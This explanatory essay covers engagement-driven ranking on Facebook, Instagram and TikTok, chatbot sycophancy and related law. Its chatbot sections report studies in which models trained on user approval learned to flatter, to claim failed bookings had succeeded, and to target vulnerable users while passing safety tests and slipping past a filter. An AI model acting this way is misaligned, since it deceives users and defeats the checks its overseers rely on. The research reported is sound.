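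Facebook then multiplied the points according to whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. In an invented example that ignores those multipliers, a friend's holiday photograph gets 40 likes and 4 comments, for a total of 40 + 4 × 30 = 160 points. An article that insults half its readers gets 20 likes, 20 angry reactions and 30 comments, for a total of 20 + 20 × 5 + 30 × 30 = 1,020 points. The article scores more than six times as high because the formula gives an angry comment the same value as a kind one.

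Facebook got some of the results it wanted. Time on the platform fell as predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. One memo found that users considered posts from close connections more trustworthy and more meaningful. But in surveys that summer, many users felt that their feeds had got worse. Researchers at the company concluded that the heavy weight on reshared posts amplified angry voices, because misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares.

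Publishers and politicians also adapted. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his company's most divisive posts were doing best. One article about things white people say had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race, while posts on self-care and animals did poorly. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India.

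These complaints do not prove how large an effect the change had. BuzzFeed had a reason to object because its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party might prefer to blame an algorithm for its own attacks. Nobody compared the parties with similar ones that the change did not affect. Still, the complaints came from several countries and fit what Facebook's own researchers found about reshares.

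### Facebook's reply

Facebook rejected the Journal's account. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then the company's head of global affairs, accused the newspaper of quoting selectively. He also said that some of the fixes researchers proposed would have had drawbacks that outweighed their benefits. A staff memo, Facebook's *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, defended the 2018 change as the result of research on wellbeing. It said that polarisation in the United States began decades before social media and had fallen in some countries where many people use social media. It also pointed out that divisive posts circulate on WhatsApp, which has no ranking algorithm.

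These are reasonable answers to the charge that Facebook is the main cause of polarisation, but they don't address the narrower charge that its formula rewarded angry posts and encouraged people to write more of them. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering at Facebook, came close to accepting this when he said that any optimisation "gets exploited or taken advantage of", and that the company had a team to deal with it.

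According to Matias and Wright, Clegg has also argued that Facebook bears less responsibility because its algorithms are predictable and people are not. He wants Facebook to police people's behaviour more closely instead of governments regulating the algorithms. But if the Polish party's account is right, the behaviour was partly a response to the ranking, so it cannot be fully separated from the algorithms.

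### Correcting the formula

The history of Facebook's angry reaction shows that a company can repair a bad measure, though Facebook took years to do so. From 2017, it counted every emoji reaction as five likes, on the theory that a reaction showed stronger feeling. But a reaction doesn't show whether someone wants to see more of the same. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to express dislike with the angry face, although doing so made Facebook show similar posts more often.

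The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to the Post's account, arguing that people used the "love" reaction 25 to 30 times as often as the angry one, so love did far more to promote posts. That is true of the total, but Facebook's researchers were worried about which posts benefited. A few hundred million angry clicks a week could give false or toxic posts a large boost if the clicks were concentrated on them.

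Facebook reduced the weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their activity did not change. Merrill and Oremus give no figures for how large these improvements were. Facebook was also adjusting other parts of the formula at the time, for example by no longer counting single-character comments, which people had used to push posts up the feed.

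A penalty can fail even when it targets the right posts. In 2019 a Facebook data scientist found that the ranking scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as high as a billion. Facebook could penalize a harmful post by halving its score, which would move a post with 400 points well down the feed. A post with a billion points would still have 500 million and stay at the top. The company could truthfully say that it demoted harmful posts, but the constraint had no effect on the ones that were spreading fastest.

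### How users got round Instagram's restrictions

People can defeat a constraint even when its formula has no flaw. In 2012, Instagram restricted searches for self-harm and eating-disorder content, using particular words to identify harmful posts. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) summarises a study of 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 that promoted eating disorders. People mostly replaced the restricted words with slightly different spellings. The 17 moderated terms turned into hundreds, with an average of 40 variants each.

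Posts with the new spellings got 15% to 30% more likes and comments than posts with the originals. Munmun De Choudhury, one of the researchers, suggested that this was because a search now brought up dozens of similar terms, which gave people more to look at. Posts with the new spellings also mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts by the wider community of people with eating disorders.

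Matias and Wright conclude that the activists who had pressed for the restrictions unknowingly made Instagram more harmful to young people. They may be right, but the figures don't establish it. The people who kept posting under new spellings may have been the most committed members, who would have attracted more reactions anyway. The restrictions may also have kept some newcomers from finding the posts, which counting likes on the remaining posts would not reveal. The study does show that the restricted words soon stopped identifying the harmful posts. The problem persists on TikTok, where *Blurring the Boundaries*, a study of eating-disorder recovery content, describes material ranging from open advocacy to hints in posts about diet and exercise.

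The Georgia Tech researchers suggested letting people search for the terms but showing them links to organisations that can help, or adding recovery-related words to the search suggestions. These changes would give people less reason to invent new spellings, though the researchers had tested neither measure.

Goodhart's law is therefore a reason to keep checking a constraint, but a weak reason to give up adaptation, since people also get round fixed rules. They can game a chronological feed, for example, by posting more often. Developers need to check the results against something other than the target, and act on what they find. Facebook's user surveys showed signs of a problem within months of the 2018 change, but the company's response depended on what it would lose by correcting it.

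### When a company would keep a costly constraint

In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a Facebook team working on false and divisive content, proposed removing a boost for posts that long chains of users were likely to reshare. Facebook had already reduced this boost for civic and health information, after early tests showed that this limited the spread of false content, and Stepanov wanted to extend the change to other subjects. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was willing to test it but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI, or meaningful social interactions, was a measure that Facebook had introduced to make its feed healthier.

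Facebook (2021) told US senators that its employees worked towards many goals, including engagement, safety and reducing the prevalence of objectionable content. Stepanov's memo suggests that engagement took priority when these goals conflicted, at least in that case.

Nearly all of Facebook's $86 billion in revenue in 2020 came from selling users' attention to advertisers. If revenue fell in proportion to use, a constraint that reduced use by 1% would have cost about $860 million a year. The real loss might be smaller. Stray, Halevy and colleagues note that better optimisation of content often doesn't translate directly into revenue, and that subscription services depend more on keeping their customers.

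Companies do sometimes accept lower use. Facebook kept the 2018 change although people spent less time on the site, because it expected the change to keep them from leaving. An employee explained in a training video, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them". Advertisers can provide another reason. In CBS News' *Facebook's response to 60 Minutes' report*, the company said that harmful content was bad for advertisers and therefore for its business. A company may also accept a constraint that covers only a sensitive subject, as Facebook did with civic and health posts. Some constraints don't reduce use, as with the angry reaction, and some increase it, as one of the rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did on X.

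Besides profit, a company can also have reason to drop a constraint because it restricts too much ordinary content. Facebook's staff memo described its emergency measures around the 2020 election as "blunt instruments" that limited a lot of ordinary content, including live videos unrelated to the election. The company removed most of these measures when it judged that conditions had returned to normal, but it permanently stopped recommending political groups.

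A company has the least commercial reason to keep a constraint when the constraint protects people who aren't its customers. Users and advertisers can put pressure on Facebook by leaving, but people who never open it can't. A constraint that lowers use to protect the public sphere is therefore unlikely to last unless the law requires it or the company's leaders are willing to accept the loss.

### What outsiders could verify

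The public can't rely on a company's own description of its ranking. In 2017 Facebook told the news site Mashable that it weighted reactions "a little more than likes", when it was counting each one as five likes. In September 2021 it published a list of the kinds of content it demotes, the first from any platform according to *Facebook Releases Information on Algorithmic Content Ranking, but More Transparency Is Needed* (2021), by the think tank New America. New America objected that the company still did not show whether the demotions had changed how far such posts spread. A list of demoted content would not have revealed, for example, that the halving penalty had failed.

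Publishing every weight would make the feed easier to manipulate, so outsiders could instead check what it shows people. With a browser extension, as in the experiments on X, researchers can count how many hostile posts people see before and after a company announces a change. They can't easily tell whether the company's change caused the difference, because users and events change at the same time.

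Bluesky makes some of this easier. Greenwood and Garg published the code for their feed, including the rule that decides which posts are about research. The network's public data also lets researchers see who liked which posts. Other feed builders there may keep their code private, so an outsider would still have to judge some feeds by the posts they show.

The best evidence would come from randomised tests like those described earlier. Facebook has run such tests, turning off safety measures for some users, who then saw more misinformation and low-quality posts. An independent auditor with access to the results could check whether a constraint was still working and how much it reduced use, without publishing the formula. The auditor would need to see every comparison, including those unfavourable to the company.

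## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

A chatbot such as ChatGPT writes a new reply for each person, whereas a feed selects from existing posts. If a company trains the chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, it learns from those ratings as a feed learns from clicks. People sometimes approve of replies that flatter them or confirm a mistake, so the chatbot can learn to write more of those, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy.

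### Three ways a chatbot adapts

- Training on ratings: the company uses ratings to change the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine what it writes. The new version then behaves differently toward everyone.
- Memory: software stores information from one conversation and adds it to the text that the model receives in later ones. This changes the replies to one person.
- Adjustment within a conversation: the model receives the earlier messages along with each new one, so they affect its reply. The effect ends with the conversation unless the memory stores it.

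Only training changes a chatbot's weights, but a developer can also personalise it by adding a user's preferences and past conversations to its input, as Gârbacea (2026) points out in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. A chatbot with frozen weights and a memory is therefore adaptive, like a frozen ranker that still receives each user's clicks.

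Hardly anyone would want to remove a chatbot's adjustment to the user within a conversation, because without it the chatbot could not answer a follow-up question. But this adjustment can produce sycophancy. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that when models could accurately infer a user's political views from the context, they shifted toward those views by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. A developer who wants to avoid adaptation can stop training on users' ratings and remove the chatbot's memory, but the chatbot will still adapt to the user within each conversation.

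### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This early assessment did not measure how much each change contributed.

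An invented example shows how an extra signal can have this effect. A user plans to put all her savings into a friend's restaurant, and the model could reply in two ways:

| Reply | Primary signal | Chance of a thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|
| Praises the plan | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Warns her kindly about the risk | 0.8 | 0.4 |

If ratings make up 20% of the reward, the warning scores higher than the praise, 0.72 to 0.58. Raising their share to half puts the praise ahead, 0.70 to 0.60, even though the primary signal is still higher for the warning.

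OpenAI's standard evaluations before the release generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. That trial relied on measures such as ratings and usage, so it partly repeated the signal that the company had just trained the model to increase. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call".

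By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to testers' impressions, and block a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

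### Which option OpenAI chose

OpenAI removed one round of learning by restoring the old version, but it did not give up adaptation. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as part of how it normally teaches its models. OpenAI attributes the update to too much attention to short-term feedback. Its promises to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight and to steer training explicitly away from sycophancy are both constraints on the objective.

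The same account included a promise of more personalisation. Letting users' feedback directly influence their conversations as they go along would be adaptive, but offering a menu of personalities would not, since a user who picks one is giving an instruction, like someone who chooses whom to follow on a chronological feed.

Neither account describes a constraint on influence, such as a penalty for shifting users' preferences. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a single thumbs-up if people come to regret the flattery. However, someone who has learned to depend on a chatbot's praise might stay satisfied for months, and Carroll and colleagues showed that counting rewards over a longer period can strengthen the incentive to change people. The new release tests are a more convincing remedy because they check something other than users' approval, but they will work only if they can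 detect the problem.

### An earlier warning from simulated users

Five months before the update, an experiment had shown how training on ratings could go wrong. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. They had it talk to simulated users, trained it on the conversations that those users rated especially well or badly, and repeated the process. Other language models played the users, in four settings:

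| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversation | Supporting a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The user trying it and having a good experience | Leave out the risks |
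| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | Agree even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Models from another family, Gemma 2, learned it too, including one with 27 billion weights.

The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward harmful replies. Even when just 2% of users did so, the model learned to identify them from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In the main test the descriptions implied that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the result held without that hint.

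Training a chatbot on approval rewards it for flattering the users who like flattery, however few they are, if it can tell them apart from the rest. Suppose that 98 of 100 users approve only of candid replies and 2 approve only of flattering ones. Being candid with everyone gets 98 approvals and flattering everyone gets 2, but a model that can tell the users apart can get all 100 by flattering only those 2.

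This differs from most user tampering because the model mainly exploited weaknesses that users already had. The advice setting comes closest to tampering, since the model raised its later ratings by changing what the user did before giving them. Williams and colleagues also tried training over conversations of up to ten turns, but the training was unstable and the harm was not clearly greater than with one or two turns.

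### Safeguards that helped or backfired

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on public safety tests, so a developer could have concluded that the safeguard worked.

They also had a second model inspect the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The filter missed these replies because they sounded like ordinary advice.

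Even where the filter caught most harmful conversations, some harmful behaviour returned because the model could learn it from borderline conversations that passed. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training on ratings. When only 2% of users rewarded harm, the trained model scored the same as the original. The tests did not contain the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

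The study's main weakness is that it involved no real people. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic and that most people in a therapy-like conversation might not reward encouragement to harm themselves. The 2% result makes this less important, because the simulated ratings only have to resemble those of a small minority. But the result doesn't show how many such people use chatbots, or whether a company's chatbot would learn to identify them during training.

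### When the model cannot tell users apart

Later work suggests that targeting is only one possible result. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give emotional support to simulated users, whose mood at the end of the conversation determined the reward. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, but the model was not told which ones. The researchers varied the share of these users from 0% to 50%.

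They tested the trained models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit community where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged half of the posters at fault. Before training, the model told 34% of these at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault. Each additional 10 percentage points of validation-seeking users raised this figure by 3 to 4 points. Without such users, it stayed at 34% to 36%.

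The model had become more willing to side with everyone. It also reassured more of the posters who were not at fault, and it told the two groups apart at least as well as before. Asking for honesty made little difference. In the runs where about a quarter or half of the users sought validation, reassurance of at-fault posters rose by 13 points when they did not ask for honesty and by 11 points when they asked the model to say if they were wrong.

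The arithmetic above implies that a model should be candid if it cannot tell 2 flattery-seekers from 98 other users. But Zhang and colleagues' other users did not insist on candour as strongly as the arithmetic assumes, and the model rarely challenged them during training, so the reward seldom discouraged flattery. When the researchers told the model each user's goal, it behaved much more like Williams and colleagues' models. It reassured at least 96% of those who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with most others.

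Hiding users' traits from a model can prevent it from targeting vulnerable people, but if approval is still the reward, the harm may spread to people who wanted an honest answer. Most of the effect remained when a separate model's rating of the conversation replaced the users' mood as the reward. The rating model's instructions did not mention agreement, but the conversations it rated included the users' reactions.

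Zhang and colleagues confirmed another earlier finding, that standard sycophancy tests can miss the change. They also tested six models that other teams had trained for empathy. When posters who were at fault asked for honesty, five of the six reassured them more often than the models they were built from did. The researchers had predicted that two particular models would show this, but only one clearly did. Like Williams and colleagues, they used simulated users, so neither study shows how large the effect would be with real ones.

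### Ratings in a commercial product

Meta's experience with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger shows why companies want to use such data. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive models that Meta refined partly with data from real conversations. Seven of the eight models released between July 2024 and April 2025 increased engagement in week-long tests, with gains of up to 19.4% on a measure of engagement depth.

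Meta took its main reward from trained annotators who compared replies, rather than from users' reactions, which it found noisy even after filtering. It used predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only to help choose training examples. Nie and colleagues call the effective use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open question.

Paid annotators are harder to manipulate individually, because the model usually knows nothing about them. But Meta asked them which replies were more engaging, so the objective was still engagement. A rise in engagement over a week also doesn't show whether people got better conversation or more flattery.

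### What memory adds

OpenAI said in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Later tests have found such an effect in many models, though not all. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* compared answers given with and without a memory profile, a stored summary of the user:

| Model | Change in agreement sycophancy with a memory profile |
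|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +33% |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | +16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | No significant change |

Some of the increase may come from the extra text rather than from what it reveals about the user. Gemini's sycophancy rose by 9% even with synthetic conversations that did not come from the user. The result for GPT 5.1, the newest model in the table, suggests that a chatbot can have memory without becoming more sycophantic.

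The way a system stores memories can also increase sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three memory systems with five models and found more sycophancy than when the models read the earlier conversations. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories from a conversation, possibly because a short note such as "believes the restaurant will succeed" leaves out the doubts the user expressed.

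*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes how a stored belief can then carry over into a new task that evidence should decide. If the user later asks how often new restaurants fail, the model may slant its answer to fit the note. *OP-Bench* (2026) describes a stranger failure, in which a model confirms a "memory" because the user mentions it, although the model never stored it.

Removing a chatbot's memory doesn't eliminate sycophancy. *PersistBench* (2026) turned memory off for five models and tested them on 200 questions designed to reveal sycophancy. Sycophancy fell substantially in all five, but on average about 30% of their answers were still sycophantic. That figure may be too high, because the model that judged the answers was given the user's stored beliefs even when the chatbot was not. It might have counted an answer as sycophantic when it matched those beliefs by coincidence.

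### The case for learning individual preferences

A chatbot that treats everyone alike also has drawbacks. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a subjective question on which 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% the other. A system that can't tell users apart can either give everyone the first answer, which disappoints 49% of them every time, or vary its answers, which disappoints everyone about half the time. A system that knows each user's preference can satisfy them all.

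Gârbacea argues that averaging people's preferences harms minorities most. Someone who differs from the majority on formality, detail and style gets a chatbot that gets all three wrong for them. The people who rate answers for training are also mostly English-speaking, Western and educated, so the average favours their norms. Gârbacea cites research in which extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. This suggests that a uniform chatbot can make public debate blander.

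Barreto and colleagues' method learns a set of features that people may like or dislike in a reply, then freezes them. For a new user, it learns only how much that person cares about each feature:

reward for this user = (user's weight on feature 1 × amount of feature 1) + (user's weight on feature 2 × amount of feature 2) + …

About 30 comparisons between pairs of replies were enough to fit the weights well. With ten comparisons, the method predicted a new user's choices about 70% of the time, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance when given the same ten examples as text. The test used artificial users whose preferences concerned features such as reply length and number of adverbs, so the result is stronger evidence that the method can learn people's preferences about style than their preferences about what is true.

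Gârbacea calls personalisation a "Pareto improvement", meaning that people with minority preferences gain and nobody loses. This is plausible when the preference is about how long replies should be, but it is not true when a user wants to be told they did nothing wrong in a quarrel, because the other person may lose.

### Personalisation within limits

Gârbacea accepts that personalisation can enable manipulation and trap people in their present views, and proposes "bounded personalization" in response:

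| Treatment | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Adapt freely | Style, tone, length, format, level of expertise |
| Adapt with safeguards | Questions of value, sensitive content, vulnerable people, emotional situations |
| Keep the same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety information, content that harms others |

*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhou, Chen and He, 2026) makes similar distinctions. It describes personalisation as a "constrained objective modifier", meaning a user's preferences may adjust the system's goal only within fixed limits. Tone and format are usually safe to learn. Inferences about health, politics, religion or emotional vulnerability need stronger consent and limits, and users should be able to inspect and delete what the system has stored.

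Zhou and colleagues also propose an order of steps. The system first discards every reply that breaks a constraint, then chooses the one the user would like best from those that remain. In the restaurant example, suppose that the constraint forbids calling a risky plan safe, and that a second user prefers blunt advice:

| Reply | Allowed? | First user's approval | Second user's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
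| Says the plan is safe and praises it | No | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Warns kindly | Yes | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Warns bluntly | Yes | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The first user gets the kind warning and the second the blunt one. Both learn about the risk, although each would have rated the praise higher. Under a weighted sum, the praise could have had an approval score high enough to outweigh its inaccuracy, as in the earlier example.

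This only works if the system can separate tone from content. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Ibrahim and others that found that training models to be warmer made them more likely to agree with false claims in emotional conversations. But Zhang and colleagues' own data show that a reply can be warm without taking the user's side. Of 52 warm replies that also named the poster's fault, the judging models counted only 7 as siding with the poster. A developer therefore doesn't have to make a chatbot cold to keep it honest, but should check its accuracy after any change of tone.

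The middle category is the hardest. It includes much of what went wrong with GPT-4o, such as validating doubts and reinforcing negative emotions. A system must also recognise vulnerable people to apply safeguards to them, and Williams and colleagues' models learned to recognise such people in order to exploit them. Zhou and colleagues have not tested their framework, and they acknowledge that the part of the system that decides which constraints apply could fail on unfamiliar requests, and that overly broad constraints would make the system refuse harmless ones.

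### Costs compared with feeds

In one respect, a chatbot loses less than a feed does by giving up adaptation. A feed has to predict which items a person wants from a huge supply, while a chatbot's users can say what they want in words. A chatbot also gets most of its knowledge from other training, so it can still write code or explain a disease without being trained on users' ratings.

Users would notice the loss of memory more. They would have to repeat their circumstances and preferences in every conversation, and start long projects again from nothing. Gârbacea reports that personalised models did 15% to 30% better than others on a standard set of personalised tasks. Users could recover some of this benefit by writing a fixed set of instructions, which ChatGPT already allows, but that favours people who know what to ask for.

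The harm is also harder for the public to see. Thousands of people may see the same post in a feed and argue with it, but a chatbot's reply usually has one reader, who may be pleased with it. People noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because the update changed the model for everyone. OpenAI said at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A model that flattered only 2% of them would affect 10 million people, but an auditor who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance of finding no flattery.

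Companies can look more closely because they have the conversations. A developer could ask a chatbot the same question with memory on and off, or as invented users who differ only in how dependent they seem, and check whether the facts in its answers change. Outsiders could run some of these tests too, but Williams and colleagues warn that a test may miss the behaviour unless its questions resemble those used in training. Usually only the company has those training questions.

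## What laws and regulators require

Both options now appear in law. Some rules make companies offer a feed that does not use a person's data, which comes close to requiring a non-adaptive system. Others allow adaptation but require companies to reduce the harm. Medical regulators let software keep learning within limits they approve in advance.

### Europe's right to a feed without profiling

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender that is "not based on profiling" (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). EU data protection law defines profiling as automated use of personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects" of someone, such as their interests or behaviour. Article 27(3) also requires an easily accessible control that lets users switch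 between versions at any time (DSA Observatory, *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA*).

A platform may still make the profiled feed its default, so the right to an alternative only helps people who can find that feed and keep using it. In September 2025 Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta over both points. Meta had put the alternative feed behind a logo, according to EDRi's *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit*. People who chose it lost direct access to features such as Direct Messages, and the app returned to its profiled feed the next time they opened it.

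The District Court of Amsterdam ruled on 2 October 2025 that Meta had breached Articles 27(3) and 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), the court reasoned that users have to take an active step to choose a feed that isn't based on profiling, so moving to another part of the app can't count as a decision to undo that choice. It also found that making people choose again at every visit leads to "choice fatigue". The court ordered Meta to keep each user's choice and to make the non-profiled feed easy to reach on the pages where it was not. Meta would owe €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million.

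Meta had said the changes would take six to twelve months, but it made them for most Dutch users on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling. Bits of Freedom had sought an urgent ruling partly because of the parliamentary election on 29 October, but the changes came too late for it because a higher court had suspended enforcement until the end of the year. In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal raised the cap on penalties from €5 million to €10 million because it thought the lower figure too weak an incentive for a company of Meta's size. The new cap is little more than Facebook's hourly revenue in 2020, and Meta would reach it after 100 days of non-compliance.

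The order is provisional and covers only the Netherlands. Meta stopped contesting the breach in that appeal but plans to contest it in full proceedings, and by May 2026 it had also taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. The order also doesn't stop Meta from making the alternative feed less convenient, because Bits of Freedom complained about missing features but made no legal claim about them.

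In March 2026 EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, filed a complaint under the same articles that YouTube makes it hard to reach the version of its feed without profiling. EDPB (2025), the board of Europe's data protection authorities, says in its guidelines that platforms should present the versions equally and not nudge people towards profiling. The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against very large platforms, has not explained in detail what Article 27(3) requires. Fabbri reports that in August 2025 the Commission was still looking for a contractor to find out how often users switch to feeds without profiling.

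### Feeds for minors in California and New York

Two American state laws from 2024 go further than offering a choice. California's SB 976 and New York's SAFE for Kids Act forbid companies to give minors an "addictive feed" unless a parent consents. Both define this as a feed in which users' posts are "recommended, selected, or prioritized" based at least partly on information associated with the user or the user's device. Both make exceptions, including for search results and posts from accounts the user follows.

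The legal definition of "addictive" does not depend on whether a product is addictive in practice. It would cover a personalised feed that led teenagers to close the app after ten minutes, but not a compulsive game with no posts in it.

It doesn't match the definition of an adaptive system either. On a plain reading, these rules would sort five feeds as follows:

| Feed | Adaptive? | Meets Article 38? | Allowed for minors without consent? |
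|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts, newest first | No | Yes | Yes |
| One "most popular today" list for everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Posts popular with people who have similar histories | Yes | No | No |
| Frozen model that receives each user's latest clicks | Yes | No | No |
| Fixed rule that sorts posts by the user's age and sex | No | Probably not | No |

The popularity list complies with the laws because it counts everyone's clicks and ignores the viewer's history. Reddit's hot score, which helped to spread the stolen photographs, would comply for the same reason. So would a shared list that heavily rewarded likes and shares. In D'Ignazi and colleagues' simulations, such a list increased the reading of extreme content, but personalisation increased it more. The laws therefore address the larger cause, but a company can comply with all of them and still run a ranking that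 learns from engagement.

New York's attorney general proposed rules in September 2025, and the state's law takes effect 180 days after she issues the final version. California's law has faced repeated free-speech challenges under the First Amendment. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld most of it in September 2025 but blocked a requirement to hide the number of likes from minors by default. People who post would therefore still learn from their audience's reactions, even if the feed did not adapt to them.

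Google, Meta and TikTok then asked a federal judge to block the law, and the judge refused in August 2026 (MediaPost, *California Can Enforce Social Media Recommendation Restrictions, Judge Says*, 2026). The judge held that a personalised feed is a "mirror" of the user's own interests, not the company's speech (Stanciuc, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, 2026). The case continues, and in September the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that the law violates teenagers' own First Amendment rights because it stops them from receiving recommended posts by other users unless a parent gives permission (Mackey, *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*, 2026).

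Matias and Wright also used the image of a mirror to explain why an audit for bias can miss a harmful loop. The image is only partly right for commercial feeds. Facebook's ranking reflected its users' reactions, but Facebook had decided to count an angry face five times as much as a like. The teenagers' interest is also separate from the company's. If a feed is a mirror, the company may have said nothing, but a 15-year-old with a rare illness still loses a way to find other people's posts about it without the feed. She could search for those posts only if she knew which terms to use.

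In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's enforcement of its own content standards as protected expression, but left open the status of feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". A company that demotes hostile posts is applying a content standard, so it may have a better free-speech defence against laws that restrict moderation than a company that ranks purely for engagement. A law that ordered every platform to demote hostile posts would probably be even harder to defend than those laws, because the government would be choosing between kinds of political speech.

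### Duties to reduce harm

Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) let companies choose which systems to use. Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess "systemic risks" from the design and use of their services, including risks to people's wellbeing and to civic discourse and elections. Article 35 requires them to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks, such as changing their recommender systems.

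In 2026 the Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings about recommenders under the DSA:

| Date | Service | Alleged harm | Changes suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Compulsive use | Disable infinite scroll over time, add screen-time breaks, adapt the recommender |
| 10 July | Facebook and Instagram | Compulsive use | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add breaks, make the recommender "less engagement-oriented" |
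| 6 November | TikTok's "For You" feed | Repeated videos about sadness, isolation or body image | Stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on stated preferences, test the algorithm regularly |

The European Commission makes similar main complaints in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) and *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). It says the companies overlooked signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the apps at night, and that their time-management tools were too easy to dismiss.

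The November findings are the most relevant to adaptation. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a reinforcing loop in which the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of it the feed recommends. TikTok has a "not interested" button, but the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*.

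A "not interested" button can fail if the system also counts which videos the user finishes. Suppose a topic gains 1 point each time a user watches a video about it to the end, and loses 5 each time she presses the button. If she finishes 20 weight-loss videos and presses the button twice, the topic's score is 20 − 2 × 5 = 10, so she sees more of them, although she has twice asked not to. If finished videos did not count, the score would be −10.

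Removing that signal would severely constrain the objective. The system could still learn from likes, searches and the button, but many people watch without pressing anything. It would have little left to learn from them, and their feeds might barely adapt. A senior EU official admitted that the target was TikTok's engagement-based business model, according to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026).

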